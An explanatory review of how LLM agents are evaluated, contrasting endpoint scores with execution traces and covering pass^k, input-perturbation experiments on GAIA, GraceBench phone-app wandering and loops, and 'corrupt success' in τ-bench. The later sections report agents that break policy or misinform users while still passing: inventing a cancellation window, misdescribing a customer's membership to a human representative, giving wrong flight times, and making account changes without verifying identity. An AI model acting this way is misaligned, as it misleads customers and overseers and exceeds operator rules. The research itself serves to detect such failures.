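# Endpoint scores and execution traces: measuring fragile workflows in LLM agents

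## What does an endpoint score keep of an agent's run, and what does it discard?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It calls tools (such as a web search or a code interpreter), reads what they return, and uses the result to choose its next step. Researchers compare agents mostly using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether a run succeeded. Most benchmarks apply this rule only to the end of the run, meaning the agent's final answer or the final state of the files or databases it worked on. An endpoint score is a number computed from that alone.

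Critics of endpoint scoring object that it hides how the agent reached its answer. An agent that goes straight to the right answer gets the same mark as one that reaches it after failed tool calls, a wrong turn and some luck.

A short run will fix the vocabulary. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, published a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. One of them comes with an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales, and the task is to find the total for food, leaving out drinks. Suppose a small team of agents takes this on, with a coordinator that chooses who acts next. The run could consist of four events:

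1. The coordinator hands the question to a data-analysis agent.
2. That agent calls a tool that opens the spreadsheet, and the tool returns a table.
3. The agent runs a few lines of Python that add up burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, but not soda.
4. The team returns its answer, 89706.00, which is correct.

A trace (developers also say transcript or trajectory) is an ordered record like this one that ends with the outcome. The workflow is the sequence of decisions, tool calls and hand-offs that the trace records. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and sets the rules for retrying and stopping. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* ranks whole systems because one model can give very different results, at very different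 costs, when its tools or memory change.

### Three ways to score the end of a run

GAIA's scoring uses only the fourth event. Every question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. A program removes formatting differences and then compares the agent's answer with the correct one. If the team had added in the soda by mistake, noticed, and started again, the score would have been the same.

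Benchmark designers usually score software tasks by running tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems, each built around a real bug report or feature request, from 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch, a file of changes to the code, and a program applies it and runs the project's tests. At least one of those tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 more check that older functions still work. The problem counts as solved if the patch applies and every test passes, even if the patch doesn't resemble the developers' own. Harder successors such as SWE-bench Pro have since appeared, and the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) still describes success on SWE-bench this way.

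A third method compares databases. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written policy, and reads and changes the records of a shop or an airline. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, the customer will accept whichever saves more money. The instructions specify the customer's wishes precisely enough that only one final database can be right. A run scores 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required facts, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it scores 0.

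τ-bench therefore scores slightly more than the final state, because the amounts can appear anywhere in the conversation. But it checks the messages only by searching for strings. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could violate the policy by issuing the return without first asking the customer to confirm, and still get full marks. The software supports further checks on the agent's actions and communication, but most tasks leave them out of the main reward, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026).

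Newer benchmarks often keep this design. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-TAU Bench, which has up to 1,000 tasks in which the agent builds a small interface for the user to fill in. An exact match of the final database still decides the result. The same paper lists ToolSandbox as an exception, which also checks for milestones along the way and for events that must not happen.

### Running the same task several times

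An agent's runs vary even on the same task because the model samples its words at random. A single run per task is therefore a noisy measurement, so evaluators usually run each task several times. The pass rate averaged over runs and tasks is called pass@1. Two other measures use the same data. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep the one that works. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues proposed, is the chance that all k runs succeed, which suits customer service, where each customer gets one run.

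Suppose researchers run a task n times and c of the runs succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Then, for that task:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For each task, pass^k is the share of k-run selections in which every run succeeds, and pass@k is the share in which at least one run succeeds. The benchmark reports the average over all tasks. If three of four runs succeed, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

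The two figures move apart quickly. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times running, in Anthropic's example, and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was only around 25%. (If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.)

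Pass^k gives information about reliability that a plain pass rate lacks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that average success cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Pass^k can, but it still uses only each run's endpoint score, a pass or a fail, so an agent that passes all eight runs by eight different routes gets a perfect result. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure the consistency of outcomes, paths and resource use separately.

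### Runs that no endpoint score can tell apart

The argument against relying on endpoint scores alone is that they discard the path a run took. If a run consists of events e₁, e₂, …, eₜ, its endpoint score is a function only of eₜ or of the state of the environment after eₜ, plus the required strings in the case of τ-bench. Two runs that match on these get the same score even if their earlier events differ, so the path can't be recovered from the score.

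Two hypothetical agents are tested on the same 100 tasks, and both solve the same 80 every time. The direct agent always takes four steps. The retrying agent takes between four and twelve, because some of its tool calls fail and it tries again. Both score 80 out of 100, and both have a pass^k of 80% for every k, so repeating the tests would not separate them. If the retrying agent's runs are spread evenly over that range, it averages eight steps, twice as many as the direct agent. The score doesn't record the extra steps or what caused the retries.

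Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* (2026) gives a real example of two ways an agent decided whether a comment on a film was positive. In one, the agent wrote a Python script that loaded a model and computed probabilities; in the other, it typed a single command. Both gave the right label. Hugging Face also added a command-line tool, with example files, to its software library and observed how agents' behavior changed. The small model Qwen3-4B, working from a full copy of the library, began reading the new files in bulk. Its median use of new tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) rose from about 2,400 to about 23,000 per run, but its accuracy did not improve.

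*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists two GAIA runs that used the same harness with different models. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64.2%, a difference of one answer out of 165. The Opus run cost $665.89 and the Sonnet run $122.49. Of the information an endpoint score discards, cost is probably the easiest to restore, since a leaderboard can list it beside the score, as this one does, while an unstable path is harder to report that way.

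An endpoint score also omits side effects, and how many it misses depends on what the benchmark's designers chose to check. SWE-bench tests the patch, so nothing else the agent did on the machine affects the score. In τ-bench, an agent that changed a customer's address to a wrong one and then changed it back would still leave a matching database, even though a parcel could have been sent to the wrong address in the meantime.

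The endpoint score is still accurate for what it measures. The chain's food sales come to 89706.00 however the agents arrive at the figure, and an agent with a higher GAIA score does answer more GAIA questions correctly. The longer path isn't necessarily worse, since the retrying agent may be coping sensibly with an unreliable tool. But the endpoint score can't be used to determine which path is better.

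### The case for grading outcomes

Benchmark designers generally chose this many-to-one property on purpose. GAIA scores only the final answer, so random variation in a model's wording does not affect the result, which Mialon and colleagues count as a strength. They also say that GAIA does not evaluate the trace, because several paths can lead to the correct answer and they saw no simple way to grade them.

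Endpoint scoring is easy to run only because people have done the laborious work beforehand. Each GAIA question took about two hours of annotators' time, including the time of two extra annotators who answered it independently to make sure it had only one answer. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions. After that, a few lines of code can grade any number of runs, and two laboratories that grade the same answer will get the same result.

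Mialon and colleagues also argue that a correct answer to one of their questions is evidence that the agent did the work, because the questions require several steps and the answers should not appear in plain text in a model's training data. They compare this to "proof of work" in cryptography, where a solution is hard to find and easy to check. The endpoint therefore carries some information about the path, though how much is less clear. In their own results, GPT-4 without any tools solved some questions for which the human annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the pieces of the answer.

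The labs that build agents give similar advice. Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Its engineers write that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes two agents that start from the same place and are both right, though one searches three sources and the other ten. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), at Google, likewise tell developers in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks.

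The advice not to prescribe one route still leaves room to check how the agent worked. Anthropic's engineers want agents to follow "a reasonable process", and their sample test for a refund request checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that it finished within ten turns. Mullen and Gunderman describe teams that watch a benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why. They recommend supplementing the large benchmarks with small tests of single behaviours, such as whether the agent ran the validator after editing a build file.

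Endpoint scores can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher at Anthropic found several faults, including that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic's rule is to distrust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts.

### Fragile and adaptive behaviour

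A long or changeable path can be good or bad, so it helps to distinguish fragile workflows from adaptive ones. A workflow is *fragile* if a small change in conditions leads to a different outcome, a broken rule, an excessive cost or a recovery that does not repeat. It is *adaptive* if its path changes in response to conditions but, over repeated runs, it still reaches the same outcome, follows the rules and keeps the cost acceptable. These are working definitions, and whoever applies them still has to decide what counts as a small change and an excessive cost.

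The retrying agent is adaptive if timeouts trigger its retries and it always finishes within its budget, but fragile if renaming one column triples its steps to more than anyone would pay for. The direct agent's regularity doesn't make it robust, since it might take the same four steps after someone swaps two columns of the spreadsheet, and return a wrong total.

Endpoint scores can catch that last failure if someone tests the agent under changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under tool faults, altered interfaces or reworded instructions by its ordinary accuracy, and capping the ratio at 1. The ratio falls below 1 if accuracy drops under those conditions, but it doesn't change if the agent takes three times as many steps to reach the same answers.

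Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, found in an experiment with 614 pairs of runs that a run's path and outcome often changed independently. They called for benchmarks that publish traces alongside answers, but left open how much two traces must differ to indicate fragile rather than adaptive behaviour.

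## What happens inside a workflow when its inputs are corrupted?

An agent workflow usually starts with a tool that reads a file and returns a table or a block of text, and every later step depends on that version. If the tool misreads a column heading, it usually still returns a well-formed table, so nothing stops the agents from using it. To measure how such errors affect the rest of a workflow, Mazhar and colleagues ran tasks with intact inputs and again with deliberately damaged ones, then compared the paths the agents took and their final answers.

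### The design of the experiment

The tasks are 32 GAIA questions with attached spreadsheets, PDFs, slide decks, images or audio recordings. A team of agents works on each question. Four specialise in tables, documents, images and audio, and three others run calculations, check claims against the attachment and put together the answer. Their coordinator is also a language model. The agents communicate through a shared memory, where each one reads the entries it needs and writes its results, so a bad table from one agent can reach all the others. Mazhar and colleagues built this team for experiments and do not recommend it as a design.

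A perturbation is a controlled change to something the agents read. Here the researchers changed the extracted table, text, image or sound and left the original file alone, because they consider extraction errors more common in practice than damaged files. They list 21 perturbations:

| File type | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Tables | swapped columns, corrupted labels, symbols in numeric cells, duplicated rows, irrelevant extra columns, changed units |
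| Documents | simulated scanning errors, altered numbers, redacted text, shuffled paragraphs, encoding errors, removed sections |
| Images | blur, noise, low resolution, hidden areas, reduced contrast, watermark |
| Audio | background noise, changed speed, muffled sound |

The damaged data is meant to look plausible. For example, swapping two columns of the fast-food spreadsheet could put soda sales under the salad heading, and the Python code that adds up food sales would still run without an error.

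The experiment paired each perturbed run with a clean run that used the same prompts, tools, stopping rules and random seed. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their choice of words. Repeated clean runs on 20 of the tasks usually, but not always, took the same path. The experiment produced 614 pairs on three models (GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B), or about six pairs for each combination of task and model.

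To compare the paths, the researchers reduced each event to a structural signature, which records facts such as which agent acted, which tool it called and whether the call succeeded, but not the event's content. The divergence between two runs measures how much their sequences of signatures differ, from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for sequences with nothing in common. The researchers also recorded whether the final answer had changed.

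### Four combinations of path and outcome

Each pair falls into one of four groups:

| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Path nearly the same** | Neither changed: 4.5% | Silent corruption: 15.3% |
| **Path clearly different** | Detour: 40.3% | Both changed: 39.9% |

The path changed in 80.2% of the perturbed runs and the outcome in 55.2%. More than half of the runs fall in the detour and silent-corruption cells, where either the path or the outcome changed but not both.

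One detour began when the researchers inserted symbols into a spreadsheet's numeric cells, which disrupted the usual parsing early in the run. The perturbed run took nine steps, compared with three in the clean run. The coordinator went through more rounds of choosing agents, and the agents ran Python repeatedly and made extra fact-checking passes. They still returned the same answer as in the clean run. Mazhar and colleagues count this as a recovery but also as a sign of brittleness, since a routine step to remove the symbols would have saved much of the work.

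One example of silent corruption is an image with a watermark added. With both the original and the watermarked image, the planner passed the work to the image specialist, which passed it to the agent that writes the answer, and the tool calls were identical. The answer was a list of fractions, and the run with the watermark left some of them out. The watermark had changed what the model read in the image, but no tool failed and no agent did anything different in response.

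A likely reason the path so often stays the same is that agents often don't notice when a value is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models, in which the tools either worked normally or failed once, returning an error message or a plausible wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so their real rate of noticing wrong values is probably below 58.8%.

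In the group where both path and outcome changed, the agents responded to the damage but still reached a different answer. The researchers attribute this to missing tools or the limits of the model's reasoning, but the four-way classification can't show which caused it in a given run.

### What counts as a recovery

Mazhar and colleagues count a perturbed run as recovered if it ends with the same outcome as its clean run, even if that outcome is wrong. They often describe such runs as producing correct answers, and their slides label the cells for an unchanged answer "Correct answer". The larger GPT-5 model answered 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly in one harness, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*. GPT-5-mini is a cheaper and faster version of that model, so many of its clean runs may have ended in a wrong answer.

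This affects both halves of the table. A detour may end in the same wrong answer. A silent corruption may replace one wrong answer with another, or occasionally with the right one.

A single clean run is also a noisy standard. Kraishan ran the same tasks twice without any fault, and the two runs left the environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, the figure was 59% to 60%, which is within ordinary variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%, although all four faults would have looked harmful if the standard had been perfect agreement.

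Kraishan's models ran at temperature 1, so the noise in the GAIA experiment is probably smaller, but it may not be negligible. The GAIA experiment used repeated clean runs to measure differences in path, and the watermark example shows that two runs can share a path and still give different answers. Some of the 55.2% of runs with a changed outcome might have changed without any perturbation.

### Differences between models

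It is not entirely clear which runs the four percentages cover. Mazhar and colleagues write that their main analysis focuses on GPT-5-mini, with results for the other two models in an appendix. But they later give the share of detours as 48.6% for GPT-5-mini, 38.3% for Qwen3-235B and 35.4% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. These average 40.8%, close to the 40.3% in the table, so the table probably pools all three models. The shares for the different kinds of path change could cover either GPT-5-mini alone or all three models.

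The three models therefore differed in how often they took another route to the same outcome, even with the same agents, tools and tasks. GPT-5-mini's lead is fairly large. The gap of about three points between Qwen and LLaMA could easily be chance, since each model has only about 200 pairs if they were split evenly, and all the pairs are built on the same 32 tasks.

LLaMA's path also tended to change earlier in the run. The researchers suggest that it may have detected the problem faster, but this is doubtful because an agent can change course without noticing an error. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to change their next action but 9.3 points less likely to treat the result as a problem. Both groups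 recovered about equally often.

### How the paths changed

Mazhar and colleagues sort the path changes into three patterns. A run can show more than one pattern, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

- **Rerouting** means that the coordinator picks a different agent, or the agents use another tool or work in a different order. It occurred in 80.6% of the runs whose path changed.
- **Extended execution** means additional rounds, retries or checks, as in the spreadsheet run. It occurred in 37.4%.
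- **Early termination** means that the run stops before all the usual agents have acted. It occurred in 25.3%, and often left an incomplete answer.

The researchers propose using the patterns to decide what to repair. Frequent rerouting would point to the coordinator, long loops to the retry and stopping rules, and early termination to missing fallbacks. This seems most useful for the two less common patterns. Rerouting occurred in four out of five divergent runs, so finding it in a trace does little to narrow down the cause.

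The effects also depended on the type of file. Damaged audio was especially likely to end a workflow early, because the audio agent stopped when it could not transcribe the recording and left the other agents nothing to work on. It also changed the workflow's path early and at a consistent point, whereas with documents the first change could come almost anywhere. Simulated scanning errors altered the path by a similar amount each time, while the effect of blurring an image varied widely from run to run.

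The results for tables are harder to interpret. The researchers write in their introduction that damaged tables mainly cause extended execution, and give a figure of 24.4%, but they report in their results that rerouting was the most common pattern for every file type. The 24.4% is also lower than the 37.4% for divergent runs in general. If both figures are shares of divergent runs, tables led to extended execution less often than other files did.

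### What the changes cost

The token ratio is the number of tokens in the perturbed run divided by the number in its clean run. Silent corruption had a median ratio of 1.0, so the typical run used as many tokens as its clean run. Detours had a median of 1.5, with the middle half between 1.08 and 2.49. When both path and outcome changed, runs that stopped early used a median of 0.71 times the tokens of the clean run, and runs that went on longer used 2.1 times as many.

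*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that perturbations raised the average token use of one model's successful runs by 73% but barely changed the median, because a few runs used far more tokens.

Some perturbations had high costs and low recovery rates. On GPT-5-mini, watermarks had a median cost of 2.1, and only 7.0% of the runs recovered, meaning that they ended with the same outcome as the clean run. (The watermark run described above, whose path did not change, was therefore probably not typical.) Reduced contrast had a cost of 1.8 and a recovery rate of 9.3%. Encoding errors had the highest cost, at 2.4, but 23.3% of those runs recovered. A token limit would cut off some fruitless loops, but it would also stop some runs that were about to recover.

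Mazhar and colleagues conclude that cost is a poor guide to correctness. They report that only 16.3% of runs costing more than twice as much as the clean run were correct, and that 76.2% of runs costing less than 1.2 times as much were incorrect.

These figures don't fit the rest of the results if "correct" means "same outcome as the clean run". A quarter of the detours cost at least 2.49 times as much as their clean runs, so expensive detours alone make up about 10% of all runs. If only 16.3% of expensive runs kept their outcome, expensive runs with a changed outcome would have to make up at least another 52% of all runs. But only 55.2% of all runs had a changed outcome, and that includes the silent corruptions, about half of which cost no more than their clean runs. So at most 48% of all runs could have been expensive and had a changed outcome. Using GPT-5-mini's own share of detours makes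 the mismatch worse.

Either the figures cover different sets of runs, or "correct" means something else here, perhaps agreement with GAIA's reference answer. In the second case, many of the resource-intensive detours would have led back to an answer that was wrong from the start.

### What an endpoint check and a trace comparison can each detect

In the slides for a May 2026 talk, Mazhar and colleagues conclude that evaluating final accuracy "misses both costly recoveries and silent failures". The talk's conference page has a stronger version of the claim, that outcome-only evaluation misses failures visible only in the trace.

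The claim about recoveries that take extra steps follows from the data. The spreadsheet run gave the same answer after nine steps as after three, so its endpoint score could not have changed. Whether such a run counts as a failure depends on whether the extra steps are acceptable.

The claim about silent failures does not hold for a benchmark with reference answers. By definition, a silent corruption changes the outcome but leaves the trace's structure nearly the same. If the clean run's list of fractions was complete, GAIA's scoring program would mark the shorter list from the watermarked image as wrong. A comparison of structural signatures would find almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that checking the outcome detects such an error and that comparing the structure does little to locate it.

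Each method therefore misses some perturbed runs that the other catches. If the clean answers are all correct, an evaluator checking only outcomes would flag 55.2% of the perturbed runs and miss the 40.3% that were detours. Checking only the structure of the traces would flag 80.2% and miss the 15.3% with silent corruption. Using both would flag all but the 4.5% in which nothing changed. The data are a good reason to add trace comparison to endpoint scores, but not to replace one with the other. In the body of their paper, Mazhar and colleagues also call for using both.

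The claim about silent failures is more convincing for agents in everyday use, where nobody has a reference answer. Developers usually rely on guardrails, which are automatic checks for failed tool calls, too many retries, low confidence or high costs. A run like the one with the watermark would not set off the checks on failures, retries or costs, while a run that succeeded after a detour might set off several. But a structural comparison would not detect the watermark problem either, and in everyday use there is normally no clean run to compare with. To find the problem, developers would have to look at the content that passed between the agents.

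### Other harnesses and newer models

All 614 pairs come from one team of agents with one way of passing work between them. Mazhar and colleagues accept that another design could correct more errors or make them worse, so they regard the exact percentages as specific to their setup. They found the separation of path and outcome with all three models and expect it to hold more widely.

There is good evidence that the agent framework affects how much corrupted inputs reduce performance. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that data-analysis tools returned to agents, while leaving the source tables intact. They tested a GPT model on the same 118 tasks in three frameworks. Its success rate fell by 26 percentage points in AutoGen, 32 in LangGraph and 39 in smolagents. No framework was the most robust to every type of corruption. In a smaller comparison with GPT-5.4-mini,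 smolagents did better when numbers were corrupted, solving 62% of the tasks to LangGraph's 32%, but LangGraph did better when labels and column meanings were corrupted, solving 79% to smolagents' 46%.

Tao and Yin also tested when another attempt helps, which bears on why some detours end well. When only the first result was corrupted, an agent that did the task a second time got every answer right, compared with 89% for an agent that did it once. In a separate test on three public tables, agents that started again succeeded in all 48 attempts with clean data and in none with fully corrupted data. Extra steps can repair an error only if they reach sound data, so a workflow's recovery rate will depend partly on whether its tools give the agents another way to get the facts.

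The models in the GAIA experiment are also well behind current ones. GPT-5-mini, the main model tested, dates from August 2025, according to Vals AI's *GPT 5 Mini*. Newer models still have trouble with silent errors. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on online-shopping workflows. They replayed a recorded run up to a chosen point, inserted a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure, and let the model continue. A judge model then compared the final answer with the required result, so success meant a correct answer, not just agreement with another run.

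The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 51% to 56% when it obviously failed, and only 28% to 40% when it returned a wrong value. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with wrong values, but even its success rate fell from 77% to 40%. In every case the model could have obtained the right value by calling the tool again, but most didn't try, and they noticed the error and acted on it in only 21% to 34% of runs. When Zhang and colleagues told three of the models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable, the models noticed more errors and called the tools again more often, but their success rates improved only slightly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't improve at all.

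These results can't be compared directly with the 15.3% share of silent corruption on GAIA. Zhang and colleagues chose wrong values that should lead to a wrong answer if the model accepted them, whereas many of the GAIA perturbations may have damaged data that wasn't needed to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how far the paths diverged, so their runs can't be sorted into the same four groups.

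## How often do passing runs hide unstable or improper execution?

Mazhar and colleagues produced detours and silent errors by damaging what the agents read. Runs with nothing damaged can also pass for the wrong reasons or by a poor route. A passing run is unstable if the agent wandered off course or repeated itself before finishing, and improper if the agent broke one of its rules or told the user something false. A run can have either problem without the other.

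Several research groups measured either unstable or improper execution in 2026. Their figures for improper execution range from about 1% to 83% of passing runs, mostly because the groups counted different things.

### Wandering and loops in phone apps

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraceBench, a test of how steadily agents operate phone apps. The agent sees a screenshot, chooses an action such as a tap or swipe, and then sees the next screenshot. The 169 tasks use ten real apps, including TikTok and the map service Amap, on physical Android phones. An agent can take at most 15 actions per task.

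To judge routes, the researchers first mapped each app. An AI agent explored the app and recorded each screen it reached and the action that led there, avoiding payments, orders and other steps with real consequences. People then reviewed the map. Each map is a graph with screens as nodes and actions as edges, and the ten graphs together hold 2,909 screens and 3,116 transitions. For each task, the researchers extracted the part of the graph that leads from the starting screen to the goal, including alternative valid routes but excluding unrelated detours.

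An AI evaluator then watches a short video clip of each step, matches the screens before and after it to the graph, and gives the step one of four labels:

- **On path:** the step follows a valid transition in the task's part of the graph.
- **Stagnation:** nothing meaningful changes on the screen.
- **Deviation:** the agent leaves the task's part of the graph, or reaches a screen that isn't on the map at all.
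- **Recovery:** the agent returns from an off-path screen to a valid one.

A loop is a stretch of repeated steps without progress, such as moving back and forth between the same two screens. Human experts labelled 3,487 of the steps without seeing the evaluator's labels, and their labels agreed fairly well with the evaluator's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 for deviations and 0.87 for loops.

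Eleven models attempted every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with step-by-step directions, for a total of 3,718 runs. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51.24%) contained at least one deviation or loop. About 65% of failed runs contained a loop, compared with 21% of successful runs with step-by-step directions and 27% of successful runs with only the goal.

Based on the published shares, about 351 of the 663 runs contained only deviations, 126 only loops, and 186 both. Deviations therefore occurred in roughly 41% of all successful runs and loops in 24%.

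Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of runs in which two models did the same task from the same instructions, with the same result and the same share of the required transitions completed. In 23% of the 1,779 successful pairs, the share of steps that deviated differed by at least 20 percentage points. In 42% of the 101 successful pairs where both runs contained a loop, the share of steps spent looping differed by at least that much. How well the agents recovered from deviations differed even more often. However, the reference routes average seven steps, so only one or two stray taps can produce a 20-point gap. Each model also ran each task only once per set of instructions, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

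### Whether a harmless deviation is instability

In GraceBench, a deviation is a departure from a map of what an app can do. The map is incomplete, and the researchers don't claim otherwise, so an agent that finds a working route nobody recorded gets the same label as an agent that is lost.

Some passing runs appear to hide improper execution. Agents deviated in 46% of their successful runs when given only the goal and in 37% when given directions, though they succeeded about equally often (655 and 639 runs, respectively). With the short instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.9% of the tasks but completed only 62.6% of the required transitions on average, so some of its successful runs must have skipped transitions that the map treats as required.

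"Unstable" also normally implies that the system would behave differently if the run were repeated or disturbed, and these figures don't measure that. A stray tap that the agent corrects on its next step is better called a detour, unless it recurs or causes a problem. Loops are stronger evidence of a problem because repeating a step that achieves nothing is rarely useful, although an agent can also loop while waiting for a slow page. I would therefore treat 24% as the more cautious figure for unsteady successes on phones and 51% as the upper one.

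Harmless detours do matter for some purposes. GraceBench was designed with software testing in mind, where engineers collect logs and performance data during the run and stray steps contaminate them. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which an agent is permitted only to fetch a catalogue item directly but runs a search first. The customer gets a correct product description, but the run still breaks its contract. The paper leaves the workflow's owner to decide whether the extra search is acceptable and to write that decision into the test. This is sensible, since the trace alone can't determine whether the search is acceptable.

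### Broken rules and false statements in customer service

Most of the evidence on improper execution comes from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which adds a telecom company to the shop and the airline. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term *corrupt success* for a run that the benchmark passes although the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user on the way. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, divides an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating. It then applies four consistency checks:

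| Check | What it compares | A failure from the airline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the policy | Offering a $100 certificate to a customer who isn't eligible |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with the policy | Inventing a 48-hour free cancellation window |
| Execution consistency | What the agent claims or agrees to do with what it does | Never making a transfer that the customer has accepted |
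| Data faithfulness | Facts given to the customer with the tool results | Quoting a total of $282 when the tools imply $542 |

Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. GPT-5 acts as the judge, and a success survives only if it passes all six checks. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each task:

| Model and domain | Pass rate, before → after checks | Successes judged corrupt | pass^4, before → after checks |
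|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% → 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% → 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% → 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% → 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% → 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% → 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt by this standard. Pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%, because all four runs of a task now had to be clean as well as successful. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the shop tasks without the checks, but lower with them.

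Some of these violations could do harm. In one GPT-5 run, a customer with regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human representative with a note calling her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, so the run passed, but a representative who trusted the note could have paid her compensation she wasn't due. In a Kimi run, the agent told a customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m.

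Other violations are minor. One Kimi run counted as corrupt partly because the agent said basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that the customer could still upgrade the cabin. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying and suggest weighting violations by risk.

A few of the violations weren't the agent's fault. In one run, the simulated customer accepted a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the run failed the execution check before the agent could make the booking. But the researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 94% to 95% for each model, so few were false alarms by their own definition. This review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

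### Counting every rule

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report the highest rate in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into checkable rules and then judge each trace against them. They applied it to 424 τ²-bench runs by three models. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

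Of the 723 violations recorded, 449 were Claude writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. The researchers appear to have found this violation in 128 of Claude's 140 runs. If so, at most 12 runs were free of it, and at least 46 of the 48 passing runs with violations must have included it. GPT-4.1 broke the same rule only 29 times and o4-mini never did, so the 83% reflects Claude's repeated breaking of this rule as much as any general problem.

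The faults can be small. In the paper's main example, a customer with seven flight bookings asked the agent to find and cancel the duplicates, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex marked the agent down for combining text with tool calls, for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. The requirement to look them up again came from a plan the language model had written for the task.

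The same method also found serious violations. In seven instances, o4-mini went ahead with account changes without verifying the customer's identity. A count of runs with "at least one violation" gives these failures the same weight as a friendly remark. Sharma and colleagues themselves ask whether an agent that does a simple sum correctly without the required calculator tool has misbehaved at all, and argue that developers should separate binding rules from advice.

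### The right result without the required check

An agent can also make a permitted change without checking that it is permitted. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a flight and says she booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date, and if the customer was telling the truth, the final database is correct. The researchers call this a near miss because the same behaviour would have broken the policy if she had been lying.

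A program detects near misses. For each tool call that changes the database (a write), the policy implies that the agent must first establish certain facts, each of which could come from one or more lookups. The write is a near miss if, for at least one of these facts, none of those lookups appears earlier in the trace. The customer's own statements don't count as lookups.

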